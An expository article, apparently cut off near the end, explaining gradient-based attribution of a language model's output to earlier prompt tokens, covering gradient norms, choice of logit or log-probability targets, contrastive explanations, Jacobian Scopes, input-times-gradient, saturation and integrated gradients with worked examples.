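# Gradient-based attribution of a language model's output to earlier tokens, and the effect of layer depth

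## How earlier tokens reach a language model's prediction

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, predicting each token from all the ones before it. Token attribution scores each earlier token for its influence on a chosen output. Gradient-based attribution uses calculus to estimate how strongly the output would respond to a small change in the numbers that represent each token inside the model. Researchers use token attribution to find the passage behind a generated statement, to look for biases, and to check whether a model's explanation of an answer matches what drove the answer (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025, *Learning to Attribute with Attention*).

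### From tokens to a probability

Most current language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard form of this design.

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has about 50,000 entries. Open models from autumn 2026 have roughly 115,000 to 250,000, according to the fact sheets in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. Each entry has an embedding, a vector of typically a few thousand numbers that the model learned in training.

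The embedding then passes through a stack of layers. At every position in the text the model keeps a running sum of vectors, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds two more vectors to it:

h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here h(i, ℓ) is the hidden state, the model's vector for position i after layer ℓ, and h(i, 0) is the embedding. The term m comes from a small feed-forward network (MLP) that processes each position separately. The term a comes from attention, which in the standard design is the only part of the model that moves information between positions.

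An attention layer contains several heads working in parallel. At position i, a head compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector from each position up to and including i, and turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of "value" vectors from the same positions. Positions after i get a weight of zero, so a token cannot affect the computation at earlier positions.

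Attention and the MLP both work on a normalised copy of the hidden state. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned rescaling. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both methods keep the inputs to attention and the MLP in a stable range, however large the hidden state grows as layers add to it.

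After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state at the final position once more and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix. The result is one number for each vocabulary entry, its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum over all entries u

Taking the logarithm gives log p(v) = z(v) − log Σ exp(z(u)). Log-probabilities are convenient because adding them across a sentence's tokens gives the log-probability of the whole sentence. Attribution explains a single number, called the target, which is usually a logit or a log-probability.

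Newer models change parts of this design, which alters the routes a token's information can take. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) widens the residual stream into several parallel streams that learned matrices mix at every layer, and compresses the keys and values along the text, leaving fewer to attend to. Other models in Raschka's catalogue restrict most attention layers to a window of the last few hundred or few thousand tokens, or replace most of them with recurrent layers that carry a running state forward. GLM-5.4, from November 2026, runs its middle 28 layers twice. If a layer has a 1,024-token window, for instance, information from further back has to reach the last position through some other layer, or in several steps through the tokens in between.

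### One prompt, followed through

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which should be completed with "Apple". For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token, though a real tokeniser may split names. The model has to predict "Apple" from the hidden state at "by". The embedding of "by" contains nothing about a music company, so any influence of "Beats" on the prediction must reach that position through attention.

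To find the layers at which information from earlier tokens reaches the last position, Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28, using about 1,200 factual prompts per model that the model completed correctly. They cut the attention links between the last position and a chosen group of earlier positions, over a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. It fell by up to 60% when they cut the links to the subject (such as "Beats Music") in the middle-to-upper layers. Cutting the links to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop at earlier layers.

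Their further experiments suggest that in the early layers, the hidden state at "Music", the last token of the subject, accumulates facts about the whole name, as attention brings in information from "Beats" and the MLPs add associations stored in the model's parameters. When Geva and colleagues used this hidden state from the upper layers to rank the vocabulary, close to half of the top 50 tokens were words that occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Meanwhile, the relation, "is owned by", seems to reach the last position. Attention heads in the upper layers then seem to copy the matching attribute from "Music" to "by". The researchers saw this copying in about 70% of predictions.

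On this account, "Beats" affects the answer mostly indirectly. Its information moves to the neighbouring position in an early layer, and from there to the last position many layers later.

The earlier findings come from GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are old models, and later work confirms the outline of those findings better than the details. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran similar interventions on 17 models. GPT and Llama models relied on early MLPs at the last subject token, as in the earlier work, but in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) still treat the route from the subject to the last position as the standard account. They add that recent studies find several mechanisms,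 spread over the subject, the relation and the last position, whose contributions add together.

### What counts as influence

The question that token attribution sets out to answer is this: given the tokens in a model's context and an output that the model produced from them, which of those tokens influenced the output? "Influenced" needs a definition, and the usual one goes by deletion. A token influenced the output if removing it would substantially change the output's probability. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, a system for computing such scores quickly, write the influence of one piece of context as a difference of two log-probabilities:

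influence(i) = log p(Y | full context) − log p(Y | context without piece i)

The output Y stays fixed, so the second term is the probability of the original answer in the shortened context. Suppose "Apple" has probability 0.6 after the full prompt and 0.06 after "Beats" is removed. The influence of "Beats" is then log 10, or about 2.3. A negative value means the token was making the output less likely. The removed pieces can be single tokens, sentences or paragraphs, and they need not come from the user. Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply the same definition to the intermediate reasoning that some models write before they answer.

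If a document states a fact twice, deleting either statement alone may barely change the model's answer, so under this definition both can score near zero even though the answer depends on the pair. A passage can also support a model's claim without influencing it, if the model would have made the claim anyway. Deletion measures influence, whereas citation tools are often meant to find support.

Attribution to context also differs from attribution to training data, which means identifying the documents that shaped the model's parameters. The exact deletion test for training data would be to remove an example and train the model again without it. Methods that avoid retraining often use gradients with respect to the parameters, whereas context attribution holds the parameters fixed and differentiates with respect to the vectors at each position. The two can look alike because training data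 attribution sometimes produces token scores as well. For example, *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) ranks training samples and then highlights tokens inside them according to how much each token's log-likelihood differs between two updated versions of the model. Those tokens come from the training set and may not appear in the prompt.

### Why deletions are expensive

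A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. Scoring n pieces of context by deleting each one in turn takes n + 1 forward passes, one with the full context and one with each piece removed. Scoring a 10,000-token document token by token therefore takes 10,001 passes to explain one output.

There is no exact way to subtract a token's contribution afterwards, because it has already spread to later tokens. Models cache the keys and values of past tokens to avoid recomputing them, and each cached entry depends on all the tokens before it. In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how to make a model behave as if a span had never been in its context. Dropping only that span's cached entries can fail completely, since later entries still carry its information. In the Beats Music example, erasing only the entries for "Beats" would leave any information about it in the entries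 for "Music". Recomputing everything after the deleted span removes its influence exactly.

The model's computation for the text before a deletion is still valid, and reusing it saves about half the work on average. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel also delete whole paragraphs first and then test smaller pieces only within the important ones, or measure the deletions on a smaller model of the same family. Together, these methods can make the scoring more than 300 times faster. Another approach removes random subsets of the context and fits a linear model to the resulting probabilities, with one coefficient per piece of context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use 32 to 256 deletions per example, far fewer than one per token, but they have to run the whole set again for every new output.

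### Gradients and the backward pass

A gradient measures the effect of changing a token's embedding slightly, rather than removing the token. If one number in the embedding of "Beats" increases by a tiny amount, the resulting change in the log-probability of "Apple", divided by that amount, gives a partial derivative. The partial derivatives for all the numbers in the embedding form a vector, the gradient of the target with respect to that token. The simplest attribution score is the length of this vector, called the gradient norm.

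Nudging the numbers one at a time would be hopeless. A thousand tokens with 2,560 numbers each would need over two and a half million forward passes. Backpropagation, also known as reverse-mode automatic differentiation, gets every derivative from one sweep backwards through the computation. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains it with a small function:

y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂), at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5

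For y = ln x₁ + x₁x₂ − sin x₂ at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5, the forward pass computes and stores ln 2 = 0.693, the product 10 and sin 5 = −0.959, which give y = 11.652. The backward pass starts at y and computes its sensitivity to each of these parts, which is 1 for the logarithm and the product and −1 for the sine. It then computes the derivative for each input by adding the input's effects through every part it feeds. x₁ feeds the logarithm with slope 1/2 and the product with slope 5, so its derivative is 5.5. x₂ feeds the product with slope 2 and the sine with slope cos 5 = 0.284, so its derivative is 2 − 0.284 = 1.716. The backward pass computes the sensitivity of y to each intermediate part only once and can reuse it for every input that feeds that part.

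In a transformer, the sweep starts at the log-probability of "Apple", goes through the logits to the final hidden state at "by", and then descends layer by layer. Wherever the last position took in a value from "Music", the sweep carries a sensitivity back along that link to the hidden state at "Music", and in lower layers it carries one from "Music" back to "Beats". Every earlier position connects to the last one through some chain of such links, so the sweep ends with a gradient for every token in the prompt, as well as for every hidden state in every layer.

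When the target is one number, a single backward pass gives influence scores for all input positions. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026), a set of gradient-based attribution methods, uses this approach. Computing the full Jacobian, the matrix showing how every entry of the final hidden state responds to every entry of a token's embedding, would take one backward pass for each entry of the hidden state.

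According to the 2015 survey, computing a gradient typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function, and always less than six times as much. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives four to five times. These ratios don't grow with the number of inputs. In one of the survey's benchmarks, a function of 50 variables, the reverse sweep took about twice as long as the function itself, and nudging the variables separately took almost 29 times as long. For a prompt of a thousand tokens, nudging each token separately would take a thousand extra forward passes, while the gradient takes the equivalent of a handful. The backward pass needs more memory, though, because the values from the forward pass must be kept until the sweep has used them. With long contexts, memory can become the tighter limit.

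Gradients save computation but lose accuracy, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change and deleting a token is a large one. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) examines the same tradeoff for a model's internal components, such as attention heads. The exact method replaces one component's activation with its activation from a contrasting prompt and measures the result. One backward pass estimates all these effects together, but some estimates are far from the measured values. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Zhang and colleagues therefore make a limited number of exact measurements, some to check the largest estimates and others on a sample that reveals the typical error, which they use to correct the remaining estimates. On the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, this lowered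 the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates.

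## The gradient norm and the choice of output to differentiate

A backward pass gives every earlier token a gradient vector with as many entries as the token's embedding. To rank the tokens, a researcher has to decide which output to differentiate and how to reduce each vector to one number.

### From a small change to a score

Let S be the target and x the vector of one token. If x changes by a small vector d while the other tokens' vectors stay fixed, the first-order Taylor expansion of S gives

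S(x + d) ≈ S(x) + g · d

Here g is the gradient of S with respect to x, and g · d is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The effect on S depends on both the size and the direction of the change. With g = (3, 4), a step of length 0.01 along the first entry raises S by about 0.03. A step of the same length in the direction of g raises S by about 0.05, and a step at right angles to g has no first-order effect.

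The gradient norm scores a token by the most effective direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g · d is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, and it reaches that value when d points the same way as g. Among all changes of length up to ε, therefore,

largest g · d = ε ‖g‖₂

where ‖g‖₂, the L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. So the L2 norm is the largest first-order change in the target per unit of movement in the token's vector. Liu and colleagues justify the scores in Jacobian Scopes with this argument.

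A small step along the gradient raises the target by about as much as an equal step in the opposite direction lowers it, so the norm cannot distinguish a token that supports the answer from one that counts against it. Signed scores, which also use the token's own vector, are meant to make this distinction. The direction of steepest increase also may not point towards the embedding of any real token. A high norm means that the output is sensitive to changes at that position, but not necessarily that the token there did much to produce the output.

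### L1 and L2 norms

Some researchers use the L1 norm instead, which adds up the absolute values of the entries. Ferrando and colleagues give the score in a general form that covers both. The two norms can rank tokens differently. Suppose one token has the gradient (3, 0) and another has (2, 2). Their L2 norms are 3 and about 2.83, so the token with (3, 0) ranks higher. Their L1 norms are 3 and 4, which reverses the order.

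The two norms disagree because they limit the change differently. The L1 norm is the largest first-order effect, per unit of ε, when every entry may move by up to ε independently. Moving both entries by ε changes the target by 4ε for the gradient (2, 2), but by only 3ε for (3, 0). The L2 norm limits the total length of the step to ε, so a step that uses both entries equally can move each by only about 0.71ε. The L1 norm therefore favours tokens whose sensitivity spreads over many entries. With 2,560 entries, it can be 1 to about 51 times the L2 norm, and the rankings can differ only if this ratio varies between tokens. One theoretical advantage of the L2 norm is that it stays the same if the coordinate axes rotate.

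The choice between the L1 and L2 norms may matter little in practice. For *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues inserted special tokens into film reviews and online comments so that these tokens determined the correct label. They trained classifiers on the altered data, confirmed that the classifiers relied on the inserted tokens, and checked whether attribution methods ranked those tokens at the top. For BERT, a transformer that classifies text, the two norms did equally well, recovering at least 99% of the inserted tokens in seven of nine settings and 87% in the worst. The plain mean of the gradient's entries recovered only 34% to 46%, presumably because positive and negative entries cancel. For an LSTM, an older recurrent network, both norms found only about half of the tokens in most settings. The experiment used rules with one or two tokens and a yes-or-no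 label, so its results are weak evidence about long prompts in current language models.

### From image saliency to language models

The method came to text from image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) began with a linear classifier, which scores a class by a weighted sum of pixel values, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but its gradient at a given image provides weights that apply near that image. The pixels with the largest gradients need to change least to affect the score most. A colour pixel has three values, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute derivative of the three, which would rank (3, 0, 0) above (2, 2, 0).

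They used the resulting saliency maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition and got 46.4% of the images wrong, against 29.9% for the winner. They had trained their network only on image labels, without object locations, so the gradients contained some information about location.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, took derivatives with respect to word embeddings instead of pixels. In sentiment classifiers, the derivatives for "I hate the movie" were largest at "hate". They also trained a network to reproduce its input sentence. For each word it produced, they averaged the absolute derivatives over the entries of each preceding word's vector, including the words the network had already produced. As the output grew longer, these averages fell for the input words and rose for the network's own words.

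Li and colleagues also reported a case where this method failed. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", a simple recurrent network had large derivatives in the second clause and very small ones in the first. Yet the network labelled the whole sentence very negative and the second clause alone positive, so it must have relied on words in the first clause, to which its output was barely sensitive. Li and colleagues suggested that first derivatives are too rough an approximation for strongly nonlinear cases.

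### Logits and probabilities

Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the raw class score, which corresponds to a logit in a language model. They explained this choice in a related experiment, where they generated images that maximised a class's score. A class's probability can also rise because the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted to isolate a single class. Explaining a generated token, however, also involves explaining the other candidates. "Apple" follows "Beats Music is owned by" because its logit exceeds theirs.

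Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how the softmax function changes the gradient. The probability p(a) rises with its own logit at the rate p(a)(1 − p(a)), and falls with another token's logit z(k) at the rate p(a)p(k). Dividing by p(a) gives the gradient of the log-probability:

∇ log p(a) = ∇z(a) − Σ p(k) ∇z(k), with the sum over all entries k

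The gradient of a token's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all logits. Suppose each token's vector has a single entry. Raising the entry for "Music" by one unit raises the logits of both "Apple" and "Sony" by 3. Raising the entry for "Beats" by one unit raises the logit of "Apple" by 2 and lowers that of "Sony" by 1. If we differentiate the logit of "Apple", "Music" scores higher than "Beats". But if "Apple" and "Sony" are the only candidates, only "Beats" affects the probability of "Apple", because "Music" raises both logits equally.

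Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) turn this into a general objection in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. But it can change the gradient of a single logit arbitrarily, so two models with identical behaviour can produce entirely different attributions.

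A language model's logit for token a is w(a) · y, where y is the final hidden state after normalisation and w(a) is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. Adding a fixed vector c to every row adds c · y to every logit. This leaves the model's predictions unchanged but adds the gradient of c · y to every logit's gradient, whichever token is chosen.

Srinivas and Fleuret find it puzzling that logit gradients in trained image classifiers do look meaningful. They hypothesize that logits also carry information about which inputs are typical of a class, and their experiments on image classifiers support this. If so, the gradient would partly reflect what typical inputs look like rather than why the model made a particular prediction. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer gradients taken after the softmax, except for methods whose gradients vanish when the model is confident.

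### How confidence changes the scale

Suppose "Apple" and "Sony" are the only two candidates, and let m be the logit of "Apple" minus the logit of "Sony". The probability of "Apple" is then p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Its derivative with respect to m is p(1 − p), and the derivative of log p is 1 − p.

| p | m | Derivative of m | Derivative of log p | Derivative of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
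| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

By the chain rule, each prompt token's gradient for log p is its gradient for m multiplied by 1 − p. If the gradient norms for m are 2 for "Beats" and 1 for "owned", the norms for log p are 0.8 and 0.4 when p is 0.6, and 0.02 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. The ratio stays at two to one because the factor is the same for every token in the prompt. The gradients for p also differ from those for m only by a shared factor, so m, log p and p all rank the prompt tokens in the same order for one answer token in one prompt.

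With a full vocabulary, the result still holds if m is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which compares the answer with all other tokens together. It does not hold for the raw logit, whose gradient can point in a different direction. Bastings and colleagues found that gradient norms from logits and from probabilities performed similarly, but their classifiers had two labels and, as they describe them, a single sigmoid output. The two gradients in such a model differ only by the shared factor, so this finding is weak evidence about models with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

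The factor does matter when comparing scores across prompts. Suppose the gradient of m has a norm of 1 at a token in one prompt, where the model gives its answer a probability of 0.6, and a norm of 5 at a token in another prompt, where the answer has a probability of 0.99. With log p as the target, the tokens score 0.4 and 0.05. The second token looks one eighth as influential, although the gap between the candidates is five times as sensitive to it. A small change to the second token would barely move the log-probability because the model is already almost certain of its answer, so a low score in a confident prediction is poor evidence that the token was unimportant.

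The factor also affects answers of several tokens. Researchers usually differentiate the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The gradient norm that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) use as a baseline in *ContextCite* is the L1 norm of this gradient for a whole response. If the answer is "Tim Cook", with probabilities of 0.6 for "Tim" and 0.99 for "Cook", the gradient of the sum is

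0.4 ∇m(Tim) + 0.01 ∇m(Cook)

Here each m is the log-odds of that token. "Tim" counts forty times as much as "Cook", and the ranking of prompt tokens depends on how the model's uncertainty is spread over the answer. *GAW-PO* (2026) describes the same effect in training models from preferences, where the few tokens with low probability dominate the sum. It corrects this by dividing each token's gradient by 2(1 − p), the L1 norm of the log-probability's gradient with respect to the logits.

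This weighting is useful for tokens that are nearly certain regardless of the document, such as a closing bracket or the end of a familiar name, because few readers want to know their source. It is less useful when the model is nearly certain of a token because it learned or read exactly that fact.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that this is a serious problem when tracing facts to training documents. They taught a model invented facts and tested whether gradients with respect to its parameters could identify the documents containing those facts. In one example, the usual log-probability gradient ranked a correct document 582nd out of 1,000. That document ranked first when they replaced the log-probability of each document token with its log-odds, which removes the factor 1 − p.

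In another of their settings, with misleading documents mixed in, the same change raised a simple method's recall from 0.01 to 0.35. Recall reached 1.00 when Yu and colleagues also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. These results are for training-data attribution, and prompt attribution may not benefit as much, though the factor arises at the softmax and so is present in both.

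The correction has to apply to each answer token separately. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the log-odds of the whole response as the target for their deletion-based method, because log-odds are unbounded and so suit a linear model better than probabilities do. The gradient of the log-odds is 1/(1 − P) times the gradient of log P, where P is the probability of the whole response. This factor rescales every prompt token's score equally, so "Tim" still has forty times the weight of "Cook".

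### One answer instead of another

The log-probability gradient also has the form of a weighted sum of comparisons:

∇ log p(a) = Σ p(k) (∇z(a) − ∇z(k)), with the sum over all other tokens k

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the corresponding identity for image heatmaps. For a language model, the sum mixes very different comparisons, because some alternatives have the wrong part of speech, others have the wrong number or tense, and a few are plausible but wrong answers.

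Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, argue that such mixtures make explanations hard to read. They consider the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary gradient scores usually put most weight on the last word, "from". It does matter, since it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it cannot explain why the model preferred "barking" to "crying" or "walking". Yin and Neubig therefore differentiate the difference between the logit of the chosen token and that of a named alternative, the foil:

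contrastive gradient norm = ‖∇(z(a) − z(b))‖₁

Anything that raises both logits equally cancels in their difference, which also resolves Srinivas and Fleuret's objection. Logits and log-probabilities give the same contrast because the softmax denominator cancels too. In the dog example, which uses a signed version of the score, "dog" has a positive score for "barking" over "crying", and "stop" has one for "barking" over "walking".

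Yin and Neubig tested the idea more widely on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" is the evidence for "themselves" over "herself". On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally agreed with this evidence better than ordinary scores did, and the advantage tended to grow with the distance between the evidence and the predicted word. The ordinary scores did not always beat random ones.

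Ten graduate students then tried to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with an ordinary signed gradient score and 65.6% with the contrastive version, a small gain. The grammar test also assumes that the model uses the same evidence a linguist would, so agreement with that evidence makes an attribution plausible but doesn't prove that it is faithful.

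A contrast also requires a choice of foil. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which studies errors on realistic benchmarks, uses the highest-ranked of the model's ten most probable tokens that would plausibly have led to a better answer. If there is none, it searches the top ten of a stronger model from the same family, such as Qwen3-8B for Qwen3-4B, and as a last resort uses a token chosen by hand. This procedure depends on judgement, and a different foil can produce a different explanation. A foil that the model would almost never produce can still have a large gradient, although the comparison explains little about the model's actual decision.

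When an answer has several spellings, the target can include all of them. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares "HIGH" with "LOW" by summing the probabilities of each label's variants and taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two sums. The gradient is the probability-weighted average of the HIGH variants' logit gradients minus the same average for the LOW variants.

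### Jacobian Scopes

All the targets so far depend on the final hidden state y, and Jacobian Scopes treats them as different directions in the space of that vector. Let J(t) be the Jacobian of y with respect to the embedding of token t. For a chosen direction v, Liu and colleagues define the token's influence as

influence(t) = ‖vᵀ J(t)‖₂

The product vᵀJ(t) is the gradient of the single number v · y, with v held constant, so one backward pass computes it. Liu and colleagues define three choices of v, which they call Semantic, Fisher and Temperature Scope. The softmax formulas give the direction v for a log-probability and for a contrast.

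| What to explain | Direction v |
|---|---|
| Logit of token a (Semantic Scope) | w(a) |
| Log-probability of token a | w(a) − Σ p(k) w(k) |
| Token a rather than token b | w(a) − w(b) |
| The whole distribution (Fisher Scope) | the direction in which a small change to y alters the distribution most |
| Confidence (Temperature Scope) | y / ‖y‖₂ |

Semantic Scope is the L2 norm of a logit's gradient, so it has the same weakness as raw logits. In one example, Liu and colleagues used it to trace "liberal" to "Columbia" in the prompt, and "conservative" to "the South".

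Fisher Scope is meant for cases with no single right answer. In a passage of Dante for which LLaMA-3.2 saw many possible English phrasings, the logit of any one word would explain only one of them. A natural measure of change in the whole distribution is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the original probabilities p with the new probabilities q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(k) log(p(k)/q(k))

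The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is therefore at its minimum when the prompt is unchanged. The gradient of a smooth function is zero at a minimum, so differentiating the KL divergence there would give every token a score of zero. With two candidates and p = 0.6, raising m by 0.1 produces a divergence of about 0.0012, while raising it by 0.05 produces about 0.0003, a quarter as much. The divergence shrinks with the square of the change, so its ratio to the change approaches zero.

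What differs between tokens is the curvature at the minimum. For a small change d to the embedding of token t,

KL ≈ ½ dᵀ J(t)ᵀ F J(t) d, where F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

Here W is the unembedding matrix, diag(p) is a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal, and F is the Fisher information matrix. F describes how strongly the distribution responds to each direction of change in y, and the forward pass provides everything needed to compute it. A second derivative through a network normally includes a term for the network's curvature. Here that term is multiplied by the slope of the KL divergence, which is zero, so the first derivatives in the Jacobian are enough.

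Averaged over random directions of d, the divergence is proportional to

Σ λᵢ ‖uᵢᵀ J(t)‖₂²

where the uᵢ are the eigenvectors of F, a set of perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue λᵢ measures how sensitive the distribution is along one of them. Computing the full sum would take a backward pass for every direction. Fisher Scope keeps only u₁, the direction with the largest eigenvalue. On LLaMA-3.2 1B this direction accounted for about 37% of the total sensitivity on average, and the top ten for about 65%. "The whole distribution" is therefore a generous description, although adding more directions improved the scores only slightly in Liu and colleagues' deletion tests.

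With just two candidates, F's only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is w(a) − w(b), so Fisher Scope ranks tokens exactly as an L2 contrast between the candidates would. The eigenvalue contains the factor p(1 − p). Fisher Scope leaves it out because it is the same for all tokens in a prompt. The scores therefore do not shrink merely because the model is confident, but they cannot be used to compare how far the distribution would move in different prompts.

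Temperature Scope differentiates the length of y, which Liu and colleagues call the effective inverse temperature, β. Multiplying y by a number multiplies every logit by the same number, so a longer y makes the distribution sharper. In the two-candidate example, doubling β would double m from 0.41 to 0.81 and raise p from 0.6 to 0.69. If the relative sizes of the logits stay fixed, a larger β always means lower entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, so ranking tokens by their effect on β or on entropy gives the same order. Changing a token usually alters the relative sizes too, and Temperature Scope does not measure that part of the effect. In models that use RMSNorm, the final normalisation fixes the vector's length before the learned rescaling, so β can vary only through that rescaling.

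Liu and colleagues recommend Temperature Scope for forecasting series of numbers, where the model spreads its probability over about 20 neighbouring values and the actual next value is only one of them. The method highlighted earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one when the series was chaotic but patterned, and mostly recent values when it was a random walk. Fisher and Temperature Scope do not need a chosen answer token, yet they matched or beat the scores that do in most of the deletion tests.

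## Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient norm measures a token's sensitivity, which is how strongly the target would respond to a small change in the token's vector. People asking why a model gave an answer usually want the token's contribution, which is how much of the target is due to the token being there. Suppose a house's estimated price is €3,000 per square metre plus €20,000 per garage. The estimate for a house without a garage is still very sensitive to the number of garages, but garages contribute nothing to it.

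In a linear formula, a feature contributes its coefficient times its value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats the gradient as the natural counterpart of the coefficients in a deep network, so gradient times input is a reasonable first measure of contribution.

### Input × gradient

For a token with vector x and gradient g, the score is the dot product g · x. It comes from the same Taylor expansion as the gradient norm, but with one particular step. Replacing the token's vector with zeros is a change of d = −x, which gives

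S(0) ≈ S(x) − g · x

So g · x estimates how far the target would fall if the vector became zero, which is how Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, explain the score. Two tokens show how it can differ from the norm:

| Gradient | Vector | L2 norm of gradient | Input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 3 | 3·0 + 0·1 = 0 |
| (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 2.83 | 2·1 + 2·1 = 4 |

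The token with gradient (3, 0) has the larger gradient norm, but the target responds only to the first entry of its vector, and that entry is zero. Unlike the norm, the score can also be negative. If the other token, with gradient (2, 2), had the vector (−1, −1), its score would be −4, meaning that the token lowers the target, while its gradient norm would still be 2.83. However, positive and negative terms in the score can cancel. A gradient of (2, −2) with the vector (1, 1) gives a score of zero, although both entries affect the target.

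Input × gradient requires only one forward and one backward pass, so *ABLE* (2026) uses it to compare language models by their attribution patterns, scoring how much each question token contributes to the log-probability of each answer option. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), researchers who study models' internal components rediscovered the method and named it attribution patching.

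The estimate can be poor because zero is a long way from x. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. At x = 9.99, the gradient and the score are both 0. At x = 10.01, the gradient is 1 and the score jumps to 10.01, although the output is only 0.01.

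Zero is also an arbitrary baseline. If someone added a fixed vector c to every embedding and made the model subtract it at the start, the model's outputs and gradients would stay the same, but each token's score would change by g · c.

### Two cues for one answer

A more serious problem affects the gradient norm and input × gradient alike. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

In f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), each input is a cue that is present (1) or absent (0), such as one of two sentences in a document that state the same fact. When both are present, 1 − x₁ − x₂ is −1, so the ReLU gives 0 and f is 1. A small change to either cue leaves the ReLU at 0, so both gradients are zero. Deleting one cue raises the sum inside the ReLU to 0, so f is still 1. Deleting both reduces f to 0.

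In this case, called saturation, the output depends entirely on the two cues, but gradient norms, input × gradient and deleting one cue at a time all give both cues a score of zero. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network of this kind to show that gradients and deletions share this flaw.

In the 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues also found saturation in a network they trained to detect DNA sequences that contain both the patterns GATA and CAGATG. On the sequence they show, input × gradient missed GATA, although the correct label depends on it.

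"Saturation" sometimes also refers to gradients shrinking when a model is confident, as in *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), a method for steering language models. Using log-odds as the target removes the part of that shrinkage that comes from the factor 1 − p. In the two-cue example, the zero gradients arise inside f, so they would remain zero for any target that is a smooth function of f, because its gradient is a multiple of the gradient of f.

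### Integrated gradients

The gradients of f are zero at (1, 1), but not everywhere between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the real input x. For token t,

IG(t) = (x(t) − x′(t)) · (average of ∇S with respect to token t at x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1)

In the two-cue example, the path from the reference (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs through the points (α, α), where f is 1 − ReLU(1 − 2α). The gradient for each cue is 1 up to α = 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5 along the path. Each cue changes by 1, so its score is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

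The two scores add up to 1, which is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). This property is called completeness:

Σ IG(t) = S(x) − S(x′), with the sum over all tokens

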